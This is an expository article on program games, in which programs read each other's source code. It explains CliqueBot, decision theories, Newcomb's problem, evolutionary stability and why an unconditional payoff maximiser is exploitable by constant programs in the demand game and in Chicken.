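# Can a decision algorithm be a best response to itself? Nash equilibrium between algorithms and the punishment of exploiters

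## Games between programs that can read each other

Game theory usually assumes that players act separately and cannot see each other's reasoning. Since the 1980s, a number of economists and computer scientists have studied games in which each player delegates the decision to a computer program, and the programs can read each other's source code before they act. Choosing a program is then itself a move in a game, so we can ask whether a program is the best choice against a copy of itself or whether a player facing it would earn more by running a different one. The obvious candidate is a program that predicts its opponent's move and plays the best response. Opponents that stick to a move regardless can exploit this program, and much of the theory concerns what to use instead.

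The setting is abstract, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, lists applications to commitments, mutually transparent institutions and interactions between AI agents.

### Three games

A payoff table shows what each player gets from every combination of actions. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. The payoffs include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player's welfare.

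The best-known payoff table is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004) illustrates it with disk space in *Program Equilibrium*, the paper that gave this field its central term. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private storage to public use. Both would rather both open their storage than neither, but each does best by keeping their own storage closed while the other opens theirs. Opening the storage is cooperation, and keeping it closed is defection.

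| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Grim (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Here the values are 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. Grim also requires R to exceed the average of S and T, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

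A *best response* is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to anything the other player does. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger for every p. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. A cell in a payoff table is an equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's payoff is the highest in its row. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

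In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | −100, −100 |

The fair outcome, in which both drivers swerve, pays 2 each, and a driver who swerves alone gets 1. These payoffs follow the order on Stanford's web page *Chicken*, which ranks winning first, then both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The fair outcome is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 5 by going straight. The marking method instead gives the two cells in which only one driver swerves, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that, oddly, a driver known to be mad enough to go straight no matter what will win, since a sensible opponent has to swerve.

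Players can also choose at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and a pure strategy plays one action with certainty. Rock–Paper–Scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one in which both players throw each sign a third of the time. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixing is allowed. A mixed strategy can only be a best response if every action in the mix is also a best response, so we can find the mixed equilibrium of Chicken by setting the payoffs of its two actions equal. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving earns 2q + (1 − q) and driving straight earns 5q − 100(1 − q). These are equal at q = 101/104, about 97 per cent. When both drivers swerve with this probability, each earns about 1.97 on average, and they crash roughly once in 1,200 encounters. The teaching notes *Algorithmic game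 theory* call an equilibrium symmetric if all players follow the same strategy, and this is the only symmetric equilibrium of Chicken.

In the third game, two players divide 10 dollars. Each asks for a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the requests add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for and any remainder is wasted; otherwise, both get nothing. *Reasonable Nash demand games* (Rachmilevitch, 2021) describes the general form, the Nash demand game, in which any number of players announce demands and nobody gets anything unless all the demands can be met together.

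The ten-dollar version has twelve pure equilibria:

- the eleven exact divisions, (0, 10), (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (10, 0);
- the pair (10, 10), in which both players get nothing.

If the requests add up to less than 10, either player could get more by asking for more. If they add up to exactly 10, neither player can gain by changing their request, because a higher request would get nothing and a lower one would get less. If they add up to more than 10, a player whose opponent asked for less than 10 can gain by lowering their own request to the exact remainder. If both ask for the full 10, neither can gain by asking for less, so (10, 10) is also an equilibrium.

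So the equilibrium condition barely restricts how the money is divided. Five dollars each satisfies it, and so does nine against one. This is because both players get nothing when their requests total more than ten dollars. Loiseau and de Kerret (2016), in *Exercise sheet 2*, set students the same game (with fractions allowed) and then a variant with a different rule for requests that total more than ten dollars. In the variant, the player with the smaller request gets it in full and the other takes the rest, while equal requests bring five dollars each. The variant's only pure equilibrium gives each player five dollars.

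One more quantity will matter, the *minmax value*: the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold someone who responds as well as possible. In symbols, for player 1,

v₁ = min over s₂ of ( max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ),

where s₁ and s₂ are the players' strategies, s₂ possibly mixed, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. Mixing can make a real difference here. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent who must stick to one sign cannot keep a good player below 1, but an opponent who throws at random can hold anyone to 0.

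In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax value is 1, since the other player's harshest move is to defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. In the demand game it is 0, because an opponent who asks for all ten dollars leaves nothing. In Chicken it is 1, because a driver whose opponent goes straight can still swerve and avoid the crash, which has a payoff of −100. Tennenholtz calls the minmax value the threat point, which fits its later use, when programs commit to punishing.

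### What a program game is

A *program game* takes one of these tables, the base game, and puts a layer on top of it.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it, without seeing what the other has written.
2. Each program receives the complete text of the other program as its input.
3. Each program runs and outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each action.
4. Both players receive the payoffs that the base game's table assigns to the two actions.

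In the notation of the forum post *Loebian cooperation version 2*, the players submit programs A and B. The first player's action is A(B), the output of A when it receives the text of B, and the second player's action is B(A). Player 1's payoff is u₁(A(B), B(A)), and player 2's is u₂(A(B), B(A)). Each programmer must choose a program without seeing the other's and cannot revise it after the exchange, but the programs read each other's text before they act.

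The construction relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with something else. Tennenholtz traces this fact to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design.

Suppose the base game is Chicken. Player 1 submits the one-line program "output Straight", a *constant program*, meaning that it outputs the same action against every opponent. Player 2 submits a program that swerves if the opponent's text is exactly "output Straight" and drives straight otherwise. Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 1, and Player 2's program is a best response to Player 1's. But when Player 2's program plays a copy of itself, neither text is exactly "output Straight", so both programs drive straight and each player gets −100. We can therefore infer little about a program's performance against its own copy from its performance against another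 opponent.

Players in the base game choose between two actions, while players in the program game choose from an unlimited supply of programs, and this changes which outcomes are stable. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the program game, when both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, with later versions by Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz.

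### Self-reference and programs that never stop

A program that looks for copies of itself needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language provides this with the expression MY PROGRAM, which stands for the text of whichever program contains it. Oesterheld points out that this expression is not necessary, because programmers can write *quines*, programs that reproduce their own source code.

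A quine reproduces its own text by using one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material. It can't simply quote its full text, because the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end. An English version is: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction ends up printing the same instruction. A program can do the same, store the result instead of printing it, and compare it with the opponent's file. This technique rests on a general result in computability theory, the recursion theorem. Nakayama uses a version of the theorem to prove that there are programs that recognise similar programs as well as identical ones.

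A program can safely read its opponent's text, but running it may never end. If a program runs its opponent and copies the resulting action, then against a copy of itself, each program keeps running the other and neither ever acts. The rules have to cover this case, and papers do so in different ways. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, in which every branch ends in an action, and adds a heavy penalty for anyone who submits faulty code. These programs can compare files and follow if-then instructions, but they cannot run their opponents. Oesterheld either assumes that all programs halt or assigns a default action, such as defection, to a program that does not. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows general programs and reduces the payoffs as the computation gets longer.

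If the game assigns a default action to programs that never halt, a program that loops forever behaves like a constant program. But an opponent may be unable to recognise it as one, since no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

### Decision theories as algorithms

A program written for Chicken is no use in the demand game. Decision theory aims at something more general. *Decision Theories*, a primer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this literature first appeared, defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes an agent's goals and knowledge of the world and returns an action or a plan. By this definition, even a chess program is a simple decision theory, since it takes the state of the board and returns a move. In a program game, the payoff table and the opponent's source code describe the situation.

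The primer's sequel, also titled *Decision Theories*, turns this into a tournament. Programmers submit code without knowing which games it will play. In each round, a program receives the source code of the game and of its opponent. It has its own source of random numbers and keeps no memory from earlier rounds. Opponents include rival programmers' entries and special cases such as a program that always cooperates, and may include exact copies of the program itself.

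No program can predict every opponent. For any program designed to do so, one can write an opponent that runs a copy of the predictor on its own source code and does the opposite of the prediction. Two programs that each try to deduce the other's output may run into the same problem by accident. A sound predictor must therefore sometimes return "unknown", and a decision theory needs a rule for what to do in those cases.

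*Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of outcomes on the act as "causal rather than merely evidential". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a formal version that disconnects the action from its causes, sets it to each option in turn and calculates the expected payoff. Everything the action does not cause stays fixed, including an opponent's simultaneous choice.

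In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses among policies, which are complete rules for how to act on each possible observation. It picks the policy it would judge best before observing anything, and follows that policy whatever it observes. The agent also treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, so a different choice would mean a different output wherever that algorithm runs, including in copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it.

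The standard illustration is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a transparent box holds £1,000 and a blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon with an excellent record of prediction scanned your brain, and she put the million in the blue box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already settled and together they hold £1,000 more than the blue box alone in either case. Updateless decision theory recommends taking only the blue box, because that is the better policy when judged from before the scan. If the demon is right 95 per cent of the time, taking one box yields £950,000 on average and taking both yields £51,000.

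Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of taking both boxes say that the one-boxers who got rich chose no better than anyone else and were just lucky in what the demon had put in front of them. In a program game, though, the demon can be an ordinary player. The tournament in *Decision Theories* can include her by adding a program with a payoff table that rewards it for matching the other program's choice.

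## What it means for an algorithm to be a best response to itself

Write E(B, A) for the payoff that program B earns on average when it plays against program A. In a game that gives both players the same options and payoffs, A is a *best response to itself* if

E(B, A) ≤ E(A, A) for every program B.

The right-hand side is A's *self-play payoff*, which is what A earns against a copy of itself. A program that earns more than this against A is an *exploiter* of A, so an algorithm is a best response to itself exactly when it has no exploiters. Vladimir Slepnev called this property "Nash equilibrium in algorithms" in a 2010 discussion on LessWrong. If A has this property and both players submit A, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

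Only B's payoff matters in this test. In Chicken, if a program drives straight into A, both players lose 100, so the program isn't an exploiter, however much it harms A. The inequality also permits ties, so A still passes if some other program earns exactly as much against it as a copy of A would.

Constant programs are the easiest to check, because they can't react to a change of opponent. A constant program passes exactly when the base game has an equilibrium in which both players take its action. In the ten-dollar demand game, "ask for 5" passes, since nobody can get more than 5 against it. So does "ask for 10", since nobody can get anything against it. In Chicken, "output Swerve" fails because a driver who goes straight earns 5 against it, while a copy earns 2. "Output Straight" also fails, because a copy gets −100 against it, while a driver who swerves gets 1. A program that swerves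 with probability 101/104 passes, because that is the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

Many games give the two players different positions, and a program then needs to know which position it occupies. Tennenholtz provides for this with the expression MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player using the program. In such a game A must pass in both roles:

- u₁(B, A) ≤ u₁(A, A) for every B that replaces A as player 1;
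- u₂(A, B) ≤ u₂(A, A) for every B that replaces A as player 2.

(Here u₁ and u₂ are the average payoffs when player 1 submits the program named first and player 2 the other.)

Suppose an algorithm for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates as player 1 and defects as player 2. Against a copy, it earns 0 as player 1 and 5 as player 2. No algorithm can earn more than 5 as player 2, but any algorithm that defects as player 1 earns 1 instead of 0, so the original is not a best response to itself. Knowing the roles can also help an algorithm be a best response to itself. In Chicken, an algorithm that goes straight as player 1 and swerves as player 2 is a best response to itself in both roles, with payoffs of 5 and 1.

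A decision theory takes both the game and the opponent's code as input, so we have to specify which games we mean when we call it a best response to itself. It is a best response to itself for a class of games if it is one in every game of that class.

### The program that cooperates only with its copies

The best-known success is the program from the previous section that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) called it MIRROR. Howard arrived at it independently of McAfee and learned of McAfee's unpublished article only as his own was about to go to print.

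Howard started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two completely rational players in the same situation will reason in the same way. Each can therefore expect the other to make the same choice, and since mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, each should cooperate. Howard found this argument strange and wanted a model that showed exactly what it assumes. He replaced the rational players with programs that receive each other's code, an idea he credits to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Howard then wrote a self-recognising program in 37 lines of BASIC.

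To check that CliqueBot is a best response to itself, we need to consider everything that a player might submit against it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, the possibilities are these:

| Program submitted against CliqueBot | CliqueBot's action | Submitted program's action | Submitted program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
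| Any other program that defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates with probability p | Defect | Random | 1 − p |

Four rows cover all of the infinitely many possible programs, because CliqueBot checks only whether its opponent's text is identical to its own. A program that never halts takes the default action and falls under the second or third row. An opponent that simulates CliqueBot or proves theorems about it still has different text, so it earns at most 1. Every deviation therefore lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 2.

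A player can't earn the payoff of 5 against CliqueBot, because that would require defecting while CliqueBot cooperates. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate back. Tennenholtz proves that in any Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who deviates gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is by definition lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. He also shows that similar programs can sustain many other outcomes in other games.

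Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect, in which every player meets every other player once. Each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A defector scores 9 points, because all nine of its opponents defect against it. A CliqueBot scores 13, with 2 points from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five defectors. Both types get 1 point when they meet each other, so the CliqueBots' lead comes entirely from cooperating among themselves.

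Howard pointed out that a program could compare just the subroutine that each player uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then recognise each other while differing in every other respect, and he thinks we should regard them as separate individuals, as we do with twins. This was his reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so face no genuine dilemma. Their interests also remain distinct, since CliqueBot cooperates with its copy even though each player would prefer to be the only defector. If the players instead cared about their combined payoff, each would get 4 in Howard's game for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one cooperated and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperation would be better whatever the other player did.

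### Similar properties

Several other properties sound similar to being a best response to oneself, and CliqueBot has some of them. An algorithm that fails in an unusual way helps to distinguish them, and Howard gives an example. He notes that one could easily modify his program to make a pair, P and Q, in which P cooperates only with Q and Q only with P, so neither cooperates with a copy of itself. He offers the pair as a model of symbiosis.

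| Program | Payoff against a copy | Most that any program earns against it | Best response to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Output Defect | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Output Cooperate | 3 | 5 | No |
| P | 1 | 3 | No |

P and Q form a program equilibrium, since each earns 3 and any other program would earn at most 1 against either of them. But P defects against its own copy, and Q earns more against P than that copy does. Two programs can therefore form a program equilibrium even if neither is a best response to itself.

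An algorithm can be a best response to itself even if its actions don't form an equilibrium of the base game, and the reverse is also possible. Two CliqueBots both cooperate, which is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of P both defect, which is an equilibrium, but P is not a best response to itself. In the base game, a player considers changing an action while the other player's action stays the same. In the program game, the other player's program stays the same, but its action may change when it reads the new program's text. This can discourage a deviation, as it does with CliqueBot, or reward one, as it does with P.

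Cooperating with its copy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be a best response to itself. "Output Cooperate" cooperates with its copy but isn't a best response to itself, because a defector does better against it, earning 5. "Output Defect" is a best response to itself even though it defects against its copy.

A program can be unexploitable without being a best response to itself. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. P meets this definition because it cooperates only with Q, which cooperates in return. But Q is still an exploiter of P in the sense used here, since it earns 3 against P and a copy of P earns 1. This is true even though P also earns more against Q than against its copy.

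The opposite case, a program that passes but can be exploited, requires some randomness. Suppose a modified CliqueBot cooperates with strangers one time in ten. A program that always defects against it earns 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. This is less than the 3 that the modified program earns against itself, so it passes, even though it sometimes gets 0 while its opponent gets 5. Without randomness, any program that passes in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also unexploitable, because its self-play payoff is either 3 or 1, and an opponent that defected against its cooperation would earn 5.

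No algorithm for the Prisoner's Dilemma can respond optimally to every opponent, in the sense of earning as much against each one as any program could. This would be a natural standard to set if, as Binmore wrote in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit an opponent's bad play. Barasz and colleagues show why no program can meet it. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X earns at most 1 against this opponent, while "output Defect" earns 5. If X is itself "output Defect", a trivially different version of it earns 5.

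An algorithm is a best response to itself if it responds optimally to just one opponent, its own copy. CliqueBot does this but does badly against others. Howard describes a program that runs on a faster computer, works out what its opponent will do and then does the same. Cooperating with this program earns 3 and defecting earns 1, but CliqueBot defects because the program's text differs from its own. It would also defect against a version of itself with one extra space.

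Slepnev compared being a best response to itself with *reflective consistency*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its present algorithm when offered the chance to replace it. The two properties differ because whether an agent would keep its algorithm depends on the opponents it expects. For example, "output Defect" is a best response to itself, but an agent that runs it and expects to meet only CliqueBots would rather become a CliqueBot, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 3. An agent that runs P and expects to meet only Q has no reason to change, since it already earns 3, the most that any program can earn against Q, even though P is not a best response to itself.

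The two properties coincide if the agent expects to meet only copies of its present algorithm, and those copies don't change when it rewrites itself. If all the copies would change with it, the properties can differ. An agent running "output Cooperate" would then keep its algorithm, because two players with the same program can each earn at most 3 on average. It would want to switch to defection only if its copies didn't switch too.

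### Algorithms that pass with a low payoff

"Output Defect" is a best response to itself because no opponent can get more than 1 against it, and its own copy gets 1. In the demand game, "ask for 10" is also a best response to itself, because every opponent gets nothing against it. Both meet the condition as fully as CliqueBot does, but a group of players who all used either one would do badly.

We can write down a decision theory that is a best response to itself in every finite two-player game. It finds one equilibrium of the base game by a fixed method, plays its own part in that equilibrium, and ignores the opponent's code. (If the players aren't told which role they have, the method must pick a symmetric equilibrium, and Nash showed that every finite symmetric game has one.) Two copies pick the same equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Changing its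 program doesn't help either, because the other program's action doesn't depend on it. This theory defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns about 1.97 in Chicken, where two copies occasionally crash.

So it is easy to pass the test if we don't care about the payoff. It is harder to pass with a self-play payoff that the players would be happy with, which usually requires the algorithm to respond to what it reads in the other player's code. CliqueBot does this crudely, by cooperating only with exact copies of itself.

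### Evolutionary stability

Biologists study a related property of populations. In the definition that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, a strategy x is *evolutionarily stable* if it meets two conditions for every alternative y:

1. E(y, x) ≤ E(x, x);
2. if E(y, x) = E(x, x), then E(x, y) > E(y, y).

The first condition makes x a best response to itself. The second covers ties, where a mutant does as well against residents as residents do against each other. The mutant must then do worse against other mutants than residents do against mutants.

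Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, applies this definition to a choice between always cooperating, always defecting and recognising oneself. Always defecting meets the first condition but fails the second. A few CliqueBots in a population of defectors earn 1 in almost every encounter, as the defectors do. When two CliqueBots meet, both earn the higher cooperative payoff, so their share grows. CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, and the second condition doesn't apply because no other program earns as much against CliqueBot as CliqueBot does. Howard likewise expected small groups of invaders to die out in a population of self-recognising programs.

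Ties can leave a population open to exploitation. If two strategies earn the same in every encounter that takes place, natural selection can't favour either, and their shares drift by chance. A standard example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A mutant that always cooperates does just as well among tit-for-tat players, since everyone cooperates all the time. If the mutant becomes common by chance, a defector that would have gained little from tit-for-tat can exploit the unconditional cooperators.

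Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy is. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, explain the apparent conflict by distinguishing several kinds of stability.

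In a finite population with mutation, even a strict equilibrium, where every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, may not last. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied populations made up of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Universal defection was the only strict equilibrium, but the populations still cycled among all three strategies.

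## Why an unconditional maximiser is not a best response to itself

CliqueBot does well against its own copies but can do badly against other programs. A more ambitious design would also get the highest payoff it could against those programs. Benja Fallenstein tried to specify such an algorithm in 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev replied with a short counterexample.

### What Fallenstein asked for

The exchange took place on LessWrong, in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which Slepnev posted in August 2010 under the name cousin_it. The post describes an agent that chooses an action by searching for proofs about what each action would lead to. Commenters discussed whether such an agent could play games against other agents.

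Slepnev doubted that a program that simply maximises its payoff could do well against itself in every game. Such a program would give a universal rule for fair division, and judging from the literature on bargaining, he thought such a rule very unlikely to exist. He had earlier written a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that both players will act alike, but it follows a built-in instruction to cooperate and never compares payoffs.

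Fallenstein first proposed an algorithm for games with two actions. It starts from the cautious action, the one with the better worst case, and switches only if it can prove that the other action has a higher payoff. In Chicken the cautious action is to swerve, which yields at least 1, while going straight loses 100 if the other player does the same, so two copies would both swerve. Fallenstein thought the algorithm handled Chicken correctly, along with Stag Hunt, which is described below.

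Slepnev then asked for a precise description of the games Fallenstein had in mind and of their correct solution, without reference to any algorithm. Fallenstein chose symmetric games, and defined the solution as the outcome with the highest payoff among those in which all players choose the same strategy. A good algorithm should:

- reach this outcome against itself or a similar algorithm;
- maximise its payoff against an opponent that plays a given strategy unconditionally;
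- "do something sensible" in other cases.

Restricting the problem to symmetric games removes most of the disagreement about fairness, because when two players have the same options and payoffs, the best equal outcome is an obvious target.

An algorithm can reach this outcome by maximising if, like updateless decision theory, it takes into account that a copy will do whatever it does. In the demand game, two copies that each ask for x dollars get x each if x is at most 5 and nothing otherwise, so the best request is 5. Fallenstein's algorithm can therefore be an *unconditional maximiser*, which takes the opponent's program as given, whether a copy or a constant program, and plays whatever earns the most against it.

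### The program that returns 9

Slepnev replied that an algorithm of this kind would not be a best response to itself, even in symmetric games. His example was the ten-dollar demand game, in which two copies of Fallenstein's algorithm each demand 5 dollars and get it. If one player submits the program "return 9" instead, the algorithm reads this program and calculates that demanding 1 will earn one dollar and demanding more will earn nothing. It demands 1, and the player who switched programs gets 9 instead of 5.

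Several other constant programs also do better than a copy:

| Constant program | Maximiser's request | Constant program's payoff | Maximiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask for 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask for 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Ask for 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Ask for 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Ask for 10 | Any | 10 if the maximiser asks for 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Asking for 10 is unreliable because the maximiser then gains nothing, no matter what it requests. Asking for 9 leaves it one dollar, which is enough to determine its choice.

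Soares and Fallenstein describe the same game with a human in place of the constant program. The human doesn't know exactly how the other player, an updateless agent, works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human expects the agent to foresee a request for 9 and ask for 1, and so writes down 9. The agent, which can simulate the human completely, asks for 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. In this game, an agent that couldn't foresee the 9 might have asked for 5, and the human would then have earned nothing.

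### The premises of the argument

Slepnev's argument rests on five premises about an algorithm A:

1. A player may submit any program, including one that always asks for 9.
2. A can tell from this program's text that it will ask for 9.
3. Against an opponent whose request is fixed, A makes the request that earns A the most.
4. Two copies of A earn 5 each.
5. A is a best response to itself only if no program earns more against A than a copy does.

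The first three premises imply that "return 9" earns 9 against A. A copy of A earns only 5, so A is not a best response to itself.

Raising the self-play payoff doesn't work, because two copies sharing ten dollars can't average more than 5 each. They could divide the money by role, with 9 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, but then player 2 would gain by submitting "return 9", since A would give way as player 1.

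An algorithm could play without reading its opponent's code, as "ask for 5" does, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would then go back to defecting.

The rules could instead forbid constant programs, but a useful ban would be hard to write, because a player could submit a program that returns 9 unless the opponent's file contains some irrelevant sentence. Such a program isn't constant, but it would behave like "return 9" against A.

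One could also accept that A is not a best response to itself but deny that this matters much. Fallenstein leaned this way in reply, granting that being a best response to oneself is desirable but doubting that it is decisive outside a tournament.

The remaining premise is that A maximises against a fixed request. If A answered "return 9" by asking for 2 or more, both players would get nothing. A would lose the dollar it could have had, and the other player would do better by submitting a copy of A.

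Slepnev had used this approach in July 2009, in *Freaky Fairness*, where the phrase "Nash equilibrium in algorithms" already appears. The algorithm there treats players who run a different program as enemies and holds their combined winnings down to what they could have guaranteed themselves. A commenter asked what the other players gain by punishing an enemy instead of maximising their own profit. Slepnev answered that it isn't an equilibrium if players can profit by switching to a different program. In January 2011 he added a note that a reader had found a mistake and that his result applied much less widely than he had thought, but his answer to the commenter doesn't depend on that result.

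### The leader payoff

The thread doesn't go beyond this example, but a general version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that a player in a symmetric game submits a program that always plays action b, and that the opponent's algorithm responds optimally. If several replies are equally good for the opponent, assume that it picks the one that is worst for the player who chose b. The most that this player can then be sure of earning is the *leader payoff*:

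L = max over b of ( min over a in BR(b) of u(b, a) ).

Here BR(b) is the set of best responses to b, and u(b, a) is the payoff from playing b against a. L is the payoff a player can get by fixing an action first and letting the other player respond optimally.

Now let A be any algorithm that responds optimally to constant programs:

1. Some action b* achieves the maximum in the formula, so the program "output b*" earns at least L against A.
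2. If A is a best response to itself, no program earns more against A than E(A, A), its self-play payoff.
3. Therefore E(A, A) ≥ L.

So an algorithm A that responds optimally to constant programs can be a best response to itself only if it earns at least the leader payoff against its own copy. The argument only requires A to respond optimally to "output b*", which is very easy to recognise, so it holds even though no algorithm can recognise every constant program.

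In some games, copies of A cannot satisfy this condition however they coordinate. Let W be the largest total payoff in any cell of the table. Two copies together earn at most W, but each has to earn at least L, even if A plays differently as player 1 and as player 2. So if L is more than half of W, every algorithm that responds optimally to constant programs has an exploiter.

### Four games

Stag Hunt is a game about two hunters who each choose what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. With illustrative payoffs:

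| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The next table compares this game with the three from earlier sections.

| Game | Best action to fix in advance | Optimal reply | Leader payoff L | Most that two copies can average, W/2 | Can a maximiser meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
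| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Defect | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Chicken | Straight | Swerve | 5 | 3 | No |
| Demand game | Ask for 9 | Ask for 1 | 9 | 5 | No |

(A constant program can also choose at random with fixed probabilities. This raises the leader payoff in some games, but not in these four.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a constant program can't induce a maximiser to cooperate, because defection is the best reply to both actions. The most a constant program can earn against a maximiser is therefore 1. CliqueBot defects against every constant program, which both punishes that program and maximises CliqueBot's own payoff. This makes CliqueBot a best response to every constant program, and it is still a best response to itself.

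In Stag Hunt, an algorithm that hunts stag with its copies is a best response to itself, because it earns 4, the highest payoff in the table. A maximiser that hunted hare with its copies would not be, because it would earn only 3, while a program that always hunted stag would get 4 against it: the maximiser would hunt stag too. That program counts as an exploiter under the definition, even though the maximiser also gets 4, more than it gets with its own copy.

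In Chicken, Fallenstein's first proposal gives two copies a reasonable outcome, but it is not a best response to itself, because it swerves for anyone whose code says to go straight no matter what. A driver who always goes straight gets 5 against such a maximiser, while two copies that both swerve get 2 each. Even if the copies could use a shared coin toss to decide who swerves, they would average only 3.

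The algorithm that goes straight as player 1 and swerves as player 2 is a best response to itself in Chicken, but it is not a maximiser. As player 1 against an opponent that always goes straight, it would crash and get −100, when it could have swerved and got 1.

The demand game has the largest gap of the four, and allowing smaller units of money widens it. If players can ask for any whole number of cents, a constant program can demand $9.99, and the maximiser will ask for the remaining cent because it prefers one cent to nothing.

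The leader-payoff condition is necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be a best response to itself, because an exploiter doesn't have to be a constant program. Suppose we modify CliqueBot so that it also cooperates with one particular program, Z, which cooperates with the program "output Cooperate" and defects against everyone else. The modified CliqueBot still defects against every constant program, as a maximiser should, and it earns 3 against its copy, which is above the leader payoff of 1. But Z defects against it while it cooperates, so Z earns 5, more than the copy's 3.

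### When commitment pays

Chicken and the demand game each have several equilibria, and the players disagree about which is best. A constant program can fix its part in the equilibrium that is best for it, which leaves the opponent a choice between a poor outcome and a worse one. A driver facing "output Straight" can get 1 or −100, and a player facing "return 9" can get 1 or 0. A maximiser takes the 1 in both cases. In Stag Hunt, the players agree on the best equilibrium, so fixing an action in advance gains nothing that two good copies don't already have. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, and neither player would make an effort to secure it.

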